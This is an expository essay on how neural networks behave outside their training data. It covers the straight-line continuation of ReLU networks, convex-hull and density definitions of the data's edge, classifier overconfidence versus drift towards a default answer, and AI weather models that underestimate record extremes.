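In a network with one layer of ReLU units, each unit switches between zero and a straight line at most once as the input moves in a fixed direction. After the last switch, the output is a straight line because it is a sum of straight lines.

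This argument guarantees only that the output becomes straight eventually. It would allow a network to bend many times beyond the data first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result about what training produces. Take any direction v from the origin and let f be the trained network. As the distance t grows, the change in output over a further step h approaches a fixed slope times the step:

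f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. A distance proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the network's slope within ε of β, so halving ε at most doubles the distance needed.

The proof assumes a network with two layers of weights, trained by gradient descent on squared errors. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions exactly, so Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks of two and four layers, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they tracked the trained network's output along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training data out to ten times the size of the training range. They then measured how well a straight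 line fit the output along each direction, and more than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99.

Those values measure how straight the network's output is, and a straight output can still be far from the true values of the function. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but with suitable settings they extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which has bends but is straight along every line out from the origin.

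When the true function is linear, the straight continuation can be exactly right. Under the same assumptions, Xu and colleagues proved that a network recovers a linear function of d inputs everywhere from 2d well-chosen examples. With two inputs, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. They also proved a more practical version, in which the network converges to the linear function as the number of examples grows, provided that the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin.

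This requirement is stricter than a linear model's. If the user assumes that a function of two inputs is linear and equals zero at the origin, two measurements in different directions determine it. A ReLU network can bend at the origin, as it does for |x|, so examples on one side do not determine its behaviour on the other. In the experiments, errors rose sharply when the researchers held one input constant during training or kept some inputs always positive or always negative.

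Other kinds of unit extrapolate other functions. Networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated the tanh function if the training range was wide enough to include the flat parts. Units that square their input extrapolated quadratics in a two-layer network but failed in a four-layer one, because repeated squaring produces higher powers than the target contains.

The operations that join the parts of a network matter in the same way. Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, to find the largest number of links that any point has. Given suitable training graphs of 20 to 30 points, a network that combined its results by taking a maximum could also solve the task on graphs of 50 to 100 points, but one that added its results together could not. Taking a maximum is part of the correct rule, and the designers had built it into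 the first network.

### Three networks fitted to x²

Rocha and colleagues compared ReLU, sigmoid and GELU units on the function x². A sigmoid unit's output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a GELU unit computes x × Φ(x), where Φ is again the normal probability. GELU and its close relatives are standard in the networks behind current language models. Each network had a single layer of 64 units and trained on inputs between −3 and 3, where all three fitted the curve almost exactly.

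| Units | Continuation beyond the training range | Output at x = 200 (truth 40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Straight line, roughly 6x − 9 on the right | About 1,190 |
| Sigmoid | Levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other | 20 to 23 |
| GELU | Nearly straight on both sides, with slopes of −5.93 and 5.50 | About 1,100 |

The ReLU figure in the last column comes from the approximate line, which keeps the slope of x² at the edge of the data. At x = 6, the line gives 27, but the true value is 36. At x = 200, it gives about 3% of the true value.

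The sigmoid network's error grows without limit on this target, because its output is bounded while x² keeps growing. At x = 200 it misses by almost the whole 40,000. Rocha and colleagues describe the network's failure as gentler because its output is bounded, but that limits the error only when the true function is bounded too. As x increases, the network's units reach their limits one after another, and the output levels off at a value that depends on the sum of their final contributions, not at 9, the value of x² at the edge of the data.

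The GELU result is less obvious. A single GELU unit behaves almost like a ReLU unit, nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on one side only. But x² rises on both sides, and fitting it normally requires some units that face right and others that face left. Two opposite units add up to

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x × (2Φ(x) − 1)

which approaches |x| far from zero. In the trained network, 34 units faced right and 30 faced left, and each group produced the slope on its own side. The measured outputs were about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200.

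The researchers repeated the GELU experiment with networks of 4 to 128 units. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. In the other network, every unit grew only to the right, so the output on the left returned to a constant. The 64-unit GELU network followed x² better than the other two did close to the data, between −6 and 6, but its accuracy there did not indicate how large its error would be further out.

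These results apply to networks that can output any number and have no layers that rescale the signals passing through them. Networks for images and text usually differ in both respects, and many of them drift towards a constant answer instead.

### The families side by side

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested many of these families on the same tasks in *TabularMath*. They turned 100 school-level word problems into small programs and ran each program on many inputs to produce a table of exact answers. In a typical task, a model might have to predict a final price from a base price, a discount and a tax rate. In the main comparison, each model trained on the 102 rows with the smallest answers and predicted the 26 with the largest. A prediction counted as correct only if it rounded to the right whole number.

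| Method | Correct on randomly chosen rows | Correct on the largest answers | Median R² on the largest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Straight-line fit | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (pretrained neural network) | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
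| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Always the largest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

The tree methods did worse than repeating the largest training answer. They could not predict anything above it, and they often predicted less because a leaf averages several rows. More data helped them mainly inside the training range. When the tables grew from 32 to 2,048 rows, XGBoost's score on randomly chosen rows rose from 1.6% to 24.0%, while its score on the largest answers rose from 0.1% to 0.4%.

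TabPFN followed the trend without finding the rule. Its R² was 0.76, so its predictions rose roughly as the answers did, but few were exactly right. Whether this counts as failure depends on the use, since an estimate within a few percent may be good enough for a sales forecast but not for a tax bill.

The test favours formulas. Every answer comes from exact arithmetic with no noise, and the formula search and the polynomials received only the basic quantities, while the other methods also received dozens of derived columns. It is also mainly a test of larger outputs, because in 82% of the held-out rows every basic input lay within its own training range and only their combination made the answer unusually large.

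Formulas had a much smaller advantage on 13 more tasks built from a harder mathematics competition, where the underlying rule is often not a short formula. The formula search got 15.7% of the largest answers right and the degree-2 polynomial got 12.7%, compared with 10.4% for always returning the largest training answer.

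## Where the edge of the data lies when inputs have many dimensions

On a graph of height against age, anyone can see that age 30 lies past the last data point. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so a graph of such photographs would need 3,072 axes. Whether a new photograph lies inside the training data depends on how one defines the boundary, and the usual definitions give different results.

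### A box around the data

The simplest boundary is a box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each input. A new point is inside if each of its values falls within those limits.

Suppose there are 1,000 training points and the new point comes from the same source. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001 values. It is the largest with probability 1/1001 and the smallest with the same probability, so it stays in range with probability 999/1001. If the d coordinates are independent, the probability that all of them stay in range is

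(999/1001)^d

The probability that a new point falls inside the box is 0.998 for one coordinate, 0.82 for 100 and 0.14 for 1,000. With 1,000 coordinates, 86% of new points fall outside the box even though their source has not changed.

More data largely solves this problem. With 50,000 training points, 88% of new points would fall inside the box even with 3,072 independent coordinates. The more serious problem is that the box also includes points unlike any in the training data. Suppose a model predicts a child's weight from age and height, and its training data cover ages 4 to 10 and heights from 102 to 139 centimetres. A four-year-old who is 139 centimetres tall is within both limits, but hardly any four-year-old is that tall. In a large collection of photographs, almost every pixel is black in some picture and white in another, so the box around them includes nearly every possible image,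 even television static.

New combinations of ordinary values also cause errors. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) cites an image classifier that failed on cows standing on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. Cows and beaches are both common in photographs. Similarly, in most of the rows that the tree methods got wrong in the table-prediction tests on word problems, every basic input was within its training range.

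### The convex hull

The convex hull excludes many of these combinations. A point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For the four measurements of the child, taken as pairs of age and height, the hull is a thin triangle. At age 7 it contains only heights from 120.5 to 121.5 centimetres. It excludes the 139-centimetre four-year-old, but also a perfectly ordinary seven-year-old of 125 centimetres.

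With two inputs, measuring more children would soon widen the hull enough, but with many inputs this is no longer practical. A point is outside the hull whenever some weighted sum of its coordinates is larger than the same sum for every training point. Being inside the box only requires each coordinate to be within its training range, whereas being inside the hull requires this of every possible weighted sum. With many inputs, these sums can differ in so many ways that a new point nearly always exceeds every training point on at least one.

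*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reviews how many random points are needed for their convex hull to fill most of a shape. If the points have d independent coordinates, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number is about 2.14^d, or roughly 10³³ points for 100 coordinates. With only 1,000 points, the box bounded by the smallest and largest sampled values of each of the 100 coordinates already includes 82% of new points.

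*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) made the convex hull central to a debate about whether neural networks interpolate or extrapolate. The paper quotes a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball, the chance that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 as the dimension d grows if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

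The second half of that statement is too optimistic. A new point's chance of landing in the hull equals the hull's expected share of the ball's volume. Frieze and colleagues cite a 2007 proof that this share stays near zero until N reaches roughly d^(d/2), which is about 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100. This strengthens the main conclusion, because far more data is needed than the quoted threshold suggests. The ball is a hard case because nearly all its volume lies close to the surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of it is in the outermost 5% of the radius, where a new point can easily fall outside the hull of the others.

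Balestriero and colleagues then tested three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cropped each image to a central patch or shrank it, then measured the share of test images that fell in the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as they included more pixel values, and became negligible long before they included whole images. Their largest patches had 147 values, which is 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet one.

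A trained network converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer picks a label from these rather than from the raw pixels. The researchers therefore repeated the test on random selections of 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
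| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With just 30 features, 99% of the test images fell outside the hull of a million ImageNet training images. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that above roughly 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

Image classifiers label most ordinary test images correctly, even though nearly all of those images lie outside the convex hull of the training data. If extrapolation means leaving the hull, then classifiers usually extrapolate successfully on ordinary images. Nearly all their failures also lie outside the hull, so its boundary cannot mark where failure starts.

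### How far outside the images are

A test image can lie outside the training hull and still be close to it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured the distance from each test image in CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, to the nearest point of the training hull. All the test images were outside the hull, the farthest by about 3,500 units of pixel distance. Pairs of training images are 4,838 units apart on average, with the closest pair 701 units apart and the most distant pair 13,621.

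The farthest test image's distance from the hull is nearly three-quarters of the average distance between two images. Yousefzadeh describes the distances from the hull as neither negligible nor very large. Moving an image onto the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the gap is more than noise. But when Yousefzadeh randomly shuffled all the pixel values, the test images were much farther from the hull than the real ones, so real test images resemble the training images in ways that random ones do not.

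Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. The distinction is sensible, but we can't use pixel distance to tell the two apart. Moving a cat from one side of a picture to the other changes thousands of pixel values, though the picture still shows the same cat.

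### Fewer directions than coordinates

Two numbers describe the cat's position, however many pixels change when it moves. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the smallest number of variables that can describe it. If photographs vary in only a few such ways, the data may cover them much better than we would expect with 3,072 coordinates.

New points can still fall outside the hull when the data have a low intrinsic dimension, because the data may lie along a curve. On a quarter circle, one number, the angle, fixes every point. Suppose the training points are at 0 and 90 degrees, with coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the straight segment between them, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). The point at 45 degrees is halfway between them by angle, but its coordinates are (0.71, 0.71), so it lies outside the hull. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, the number of training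 points needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially as a bent line turned through more dimensions. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more coordinates around it did not increase the number needed.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should then measure the hull along the curve, using variables such as the angle. The experiments used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 128 units in the last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those 128 activations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original classification accuracy. With four or eight numbers, almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training data, and with 16 about half were.

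*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, in that most predictions fall outside the hull of the raw data but are close to interpolation along the underlying curved surface. The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the second is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The last hidden layer is trained to separate ten classes, so it can discard most of what distinguishes one picture from another. That alone may explain why a few numbers are enough to describe a picture in that layer.

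Compression can also move points from outside the hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to draw the corners of a many-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube is in the hull of the others, but in the drawings many appeared surrounded by other corners. An input unlike anything in training could likewise land among familiar ones if compression discards the measurements that set it apart.

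### Distance and density

The hull keeps some value for data with fewer columns. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets and scored the test points inside and outside the training hull separately. The F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and is at most 1, was lower outside for each of them:

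| Classifier | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

A gap of 0.04 to 0.09 is modest, and crossing the hull may not cause it, because points inside a hull also tend to be nearer to training points than those outside. Bonnasse-Gahot separated the two effects using the 16-number spaces, where test images fell on both sides of the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors much better than hull membership, whose effect was unreliable across networks and datasets. The networks were likely to label a point just outside the hull correctly if it had close neighbours, more so than a point inside the hull but far from any training example.

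The same pattern appears in chemistry. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) studied models that use the arrangement of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the forces on them. One of their datasets has liquid water for training and 54 forms of ice for testing. When they described each arrangement using only the two main directions of variation in the data, every test point was inside the training hull, but with 10 to 20 directions, almost none were. Almost all test points were outside even for a gold cluster that kept the same structure throughout the simulation.

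The researchers also found that the models they examined reached their best accuracy only by using enough directions to leave most test points outside the hull. These models were therefore not relying on just the few directions in which the hull contains the test points. This counts against explaining all success as interpolation in a small hidden space, at least for these models, which are linear in their features.

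As an alternative to the hull, Zeni and colleagues estimated how densely the training points surround each test point:

density = (k − 1) / (M × V)

Here M is the number of training points and V is the volume of the sphere that reaches the k nearest of them, calculated in the data's intrinsic dimension. In every dataset tested, errors in the predicted forces rose as this density fell. But the relation varied with the material, the model and the features used to describe the atoms, so no single density marks the edge of the data in all cases.

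Recent work on extrapolation uses density to define the edge of the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction in regions with enough training data, without reference to a hull. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives the hull as one way to define the edge, but argues that most points in high dimensions fall outside it and that building it takes too much computation. The computation is less of a problem than it seems, because testing a single point requires only a search for suitable weights, which Barbiero and colleagues note a standard optimisation program can do efficiently.

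### An edge that depends on the model and the task

Density still requires a choice of which inputs count as close. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, take the choice from the network itself. They define the similarity of two inputs as

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x would change if each parameter changed slightly. When K is large, a training step that alters the answer at x′ also alters the answer at x. The network's final output at x is its output before training plus a correction from every training example, weighted by K over the whole course of training. Pedro Domingos published this result in 2020 for idealised gradient descent, and Guo and colleagues extend it, for the average output, to the randomised training methods in common use.

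By this measure, two pictures with very different pixels can be neighbours, and two with similar pixels can be far apart. An input is beyond the edge of the data if its K with every training example stays at zero, because training has not affected the answer there. A large K does not guarantee a right answer. A network that classifies animals by the background might treat a cow on a beach as a close neighbour of training pictures that show other animals on beaches.

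The edge also depends on the rule the model is meant to learn. A common kind of guarantee bounds the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a distance between the two populations. Adcock and colleagues point out that this bound becomes pessimistic with many inputs. If training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and test inputs fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, the distance grows in proportion to δ√d, where d is the number of inputs. For the same δ, it is 100 times larger with 10,000 inputs than with one, and more training data does not reduce it. Yet when they trained networks to predict the weight of an aircraft wing and the flow of a fluid, the error on distant test data kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than on familiar data.

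Their theorem for very smooth functions instead gives each input its own limit. Suppose the test range for input i is ωᵢ times as wide as its training range. For a finite number of inputs, the condition for the theorem's error rate comes down to

b₁(r₁ − 1) + b₂(r₂ − 1) + … < ε, with rᵢ = (ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1))^(2/p − 1)

The number bᵢ is smaller the more smoothly the output depends on input i, ε is a fixed budget, and p sets the rate at which the error shrinks. At p = 1/2, r − 1 is 7 when a range is widened by a quarter and about 487 when it is made four times as wide. An input whose b is one-seventieth of another's can therefore go out to four times its training range with the same share of the budget that the other needs to go out to 1.25 times its own. Calculating where the edge lies requires the b's, which the training data alone do not reveal, although the training procedure does not need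 them.

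## How networks fail on images, text and weather far from their training data

Two well-known results about inputs much stranger than ordinary test photographs seem to conflict. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of its answer as an input grows without limit. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become stranger, a network's output tends to drift towards one fixed, usually unconfident answer.

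### Why a growing input makes a classifier certain

Far from the data, a ReLU network continues in straight lines, and in a classifier each label's raw score follows its own line.

The proof by Hein and colleagues starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, within each of which every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the score for label i is

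zᵢ = α × (vᵢ · x) + aᵢ

where vᵢ · x is the slope of that label's score along the line and aᵢ is a constant. Unless two labels tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the steepest label and every other label grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the steepest label approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier has two labels and its constants are zero. If an input produces a score gap of 0.5, softmax gives the leading label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 0.993. Multiplying it by twenty raises the probability to 0.99995, even though the larger input contains no more evidence for the label.

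A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the same classifier still reaches a confidence of 0.993, but when the input is multiplied by a hundred instead of ten. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of this kind can remove the problem and that the architecture has to change. They also proved that networks made of bell-shaped units give all labels nearly equal probabilities far from the training data, because each unit's contribution fades with distance from a training point.

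The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but no pixel can be brighter than white. The researchers multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then reduced every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum, to make the images valid again. At a multiplier of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the pixel values at the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks. Each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images, so a limit on brightness doesn't prevent near-certainty about meaningless pictures.

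The same networks had lower confidence on unfamiliar images that had not been scaled up. The table gives the average confidence of two of these networks, each with ten labels.

| Test images | Network trained on digits | Network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the familiar kind | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Related images (letters; photographs of other objects) | 82.1% | 76.4% |
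| Less related images (greyscale photographs; house numbers) | 49.2% | 80.0% |
| Smoothed random noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

With ten labels, equal probabilities would be 10% each. Both networks were less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but their confidence stayed well above 10%. The digit network's confidence fell steadily as the images became less like digits. The photograph network was more confident about noise than about photographs of unfamiliar objects. For the last row, a search program changed each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the confidence. The altered pictures still looked like noise.

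Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class equal probability when shown noise, including the worst noise that such a search could find. This cut the photograph network's confidence on ordinary noise from 82.5% to 10% without increasing its errors on familiar photographs. The training helped mainly with inputs like those it included. Confidence on photographs of other objects stayed at 76.4%, and multiplying a noise image by about 45 typically still raised confidence to 99.9%.

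### Drift towards the default answer

The default answer is the single output that would do best on the training data if the model ignored its input. In symbols, it is the constant f that minimises the training loss

(1/n) × [L(y₁, f) + … + L(yₙ, f)]

With a squared loss, the default answer for the child's four heights is their average, 121 centimetres. For a classifier trained with the logarithmic loss, the default answer is the share of each label in the training data. If ten labels are equally common, each gets 10%. If 90% of the training pictures show harmless moles, the default answer is "harmless, 90%".

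Kang and colleagues tested whether outputs move towards this answer as inputs become less like the training data. They used eight datasets:

- small photographs with artificial corruptions;
- ImageNet photographs, tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes;
- household objects, trained on product pictures and tested on other styles such as clip art;
- two collections, one of living things and one of objects, tested on new subtypes of familiar classes;
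- skin-lesion images from patients in different countries;
- faces with increasing blur;
- Amazon reviews by different groups of users.

Some networks learned to predict label probabilities under the logarithmic loss. Others learned to predict the reward for each possible decision under a squared loss. The rest learned to predict a number and a standard deviation, under a loss that penalises both a wrong number and a badly chosen standard deviation.

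The researchers measured how strange the new inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them apart from the training inputs. Their score is the average probability the classifier gives to a new input being new. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two apart, and 1 means it always can. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the default answer under all three losses.

Networks that predict a standard deviation predicted a larger one on strange inputs. This fits a drift to the default answer, which for this loss combines the average of all the training labels with their full spread. It also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that strange inputs merely make all of a network's outputs smaller. That shrinkage would lower a classifier's confidence too, but it would not make the predicted standard deviation grow.

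The strangeness score measures how easily a program can tell two datasets apart, which doesn't always match how hard the new one is to label. A new dataset of only one familiar kind of picture would score high even if the network labelled every picture correctly. The evidence from text is also weaker than that from images. The Amazon reviews were the only text, and Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift by keeping only the new reviews that were misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may account for part of the drift.

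### Why the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signals by weights and adds constants called bias terms. Training adjusts the weights to patterns in the training inputs. An input unlike the training data contains fewer of these patterns, so less of its signal passes through each layer. The bias terms are the same for every input, and when the signal is weak, they determine most of the output.

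Kang and colleagues measured the signals inside networks trained on digits and on small photographs. The more they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the smaller the signals became in the later layers. When they calculated what the networks would output if the signal near the end were zero, the result closely matched the default answer. They found the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

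The paper's mathematical analysis covers a simplified ReLU network with two labels and one bias term at the end. That network's final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples that it classifies by the smallest margin. The bias matches the default answer if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the theory does not guarantee that they do.

The drift also has exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to mislead a classifier, the signals grew and the outputs moved away from the default answer. In networks that estimate age from faces, blur pulled the estimates towards the default, but scattered extreme pixels (impulse noise) raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't yet know how to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will produce the drift.

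### How both findings can be true

Hein and colleagues increased the size of an input while keeping its direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed its direction, meaning the pattern of large and small values, while the pixel values stayed within their normal range. A single score with two inputs is enough to illustrate the difference:

score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b

With weights (3, 4) and a bias term b, the input (0.6, 0.8) gives a score of 5 + b. Ten times that input gives 50 + b, so as the input grows, it contributes more to the score relative to b. The input (0.8, −0.6) is as long as the original but at a right angle to the weights, so its score is 2.4 − 2.4 + b, or just b.

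Most directions are close to a right angle with the weights when there are many inputs, but few are when there are only two. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, a random direction typically produces only about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of the signal of the best-aligned direction. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a real network has many layers and many sets of weights, and the photograph network's 82.5% confidence on noise is well above what it would suggest. It still helps explain the exceptions, because someone who alters an image to mislead a classifier is searching for the rare directions that line up with the weights.

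A network trained to be unsure about outliers can still be highly confident far from its training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a two-label problem in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. The network's confidence fell just outside the training data but became high again much further out.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, rescales the signals from each input to a common size. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the network's scores bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 as the input grows. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, does not guarantee this because it takes its scale from the training data. Bounded scores can still produce extreme confidence, since a gap of 10 between scores is enough for 99.995%. Kang and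 colleagues found a similar pattern of drift with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, so layer normalisation does not seem to restore the weakened signals behind the drift.

For most strange images, then, the drift is the better predictor of which way confidence will move, though not of how far it will fall. The same is probably true of text, because a sentence is made of entries from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up like a number. The theorem about growing inputs matters more for measurements with no fixed upper limit, such as sums of money or some sensor readings, and for deliberately altered images.

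### Record-breaking weather in 2020

Weather forecasting provides one of the largest tests of models outside their training range. Physics-based forecasts start from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solve equations for how it will move. Since 2022, several AI models have instead learned from decades of past weather, mostly from the ERA5 dataset. ERA5 combines old observations with a physical model to reconstruct the atmosphere hour by hour. These AI models are now more accurate than the best physics-based forecasts on most standard scores.

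Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined forecasts of weather more extreme than anything in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in that period for each patch of land and each calendar month. In the data for 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one place at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

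The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes. The difference was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank after five days. The AI models also forecast too few records. They tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between two of them is less reassuring than one might expect.

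The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit, soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a town's August record is 38 degrees and the forecasts stay close to it, they will be about 1 degree too low on a day that reaches 39 and about 4 degrees too low on a day that reaches 42. HRES has no such cap, because its equations do not depend on past records.

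A soft cap is different from a drift to the default answer. A model that fell back on its default would forecast roughly average weather, whereas these models still forecast very hot weather, but not as hot as what occurred. Because the forecast is plausible, there is little reason to doubt it until the day comes.

### How much of the effect comes from selection

Comparing models only on days that turned out to be extreme can favor a model that forecasts extremes too often, because the test leaves out its false alarms. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also compared errors at the places and times for which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily use had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had the smaller errors.

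Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Beyond the record*. Each of the three AI models produces a single forecast, and training with a squared loss or something close to it makes that forecast an average over the possible outcomes. Even a perfect average underestimates how extreme the weather was on days chosen for being extreme, and the error grows as the weather gets more extreme.

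To see why, write the departure from normal temperature as y = m + e, where m is the part that anyone could predict and e is chance. The best possible forecast under a squared loss is m. If m and e follow independent normal distributions around zero with variances s² and t², then on days with departure y the forecast falls short by an average of

y × t² / (s² + t²)

If a tenth of the variance in temperature is due to chance, the average shortfall is 1 degree on days 10 degrees above normal and 2 degrees on days 20 degrees above normal. A linear increase in error therefore does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

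This explains the slope but not why HRES fell short by less. Although HRES is a single simulated outcome rather than an average, the formula would give it the same average shortfall if it were a random draw from the same range of outcomes, because the randomness in the draw would be unrelated to the randomness in the weather. Averaging does help explain why the AI models forecast too few records, since an average breaks a record less often than individual outcomes do.

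The choice of reference data explains part of the difference between the AI models and HRES for temperature. Following standard practice, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European Centre's own estimate of the atmosphere. The two references disagree about many records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against each reference in turn. On temperature records selected from ERA5, at two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the Centre's estimate. HRES was more accurate on the strength of record winds with either reference.

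The evidence that these AI models underestimate record winds is therefore firmer than the evidence on temperature. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with adapted AI models against the same reference, and HRES did better, but the Centre, which runs HRES, also produced that reference.

### Dubai's rain and storms removed from training

Rainfall that sets a record in one region may be ordinary in another. In 2024, Dubai had about twice the maximum rainfall for the region in the training data, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). An AI model still forecast it up to eight days ahead. Zhang and colleagues, who identify the model as GraphCast, suggest that such forecasts may succeed when the event develops similarly to past extremes in other regions.

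The Dubai storm shows a weakness in using local records to decide what lies outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues count an event as extrapolation if one variable goes beyond its recorded range at that location, which applies the box definition separately to each location. But GraphCast trained on the whole globe, so its training data could include storms of this kind elsewhere even if it had none over Dubai.

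A more direct test is to remove a kind of event from the training data and train the same model again. Researchers did this with tropical cyclones and FourCastNet, an AI weather model. Zhang and colleagues report that its cyclone forecasts were substantially better when the training data included cyclones. This difference comes from the training data, whereas a comparison of GraphCast with HRES also involves different kinds of model and different reference data.

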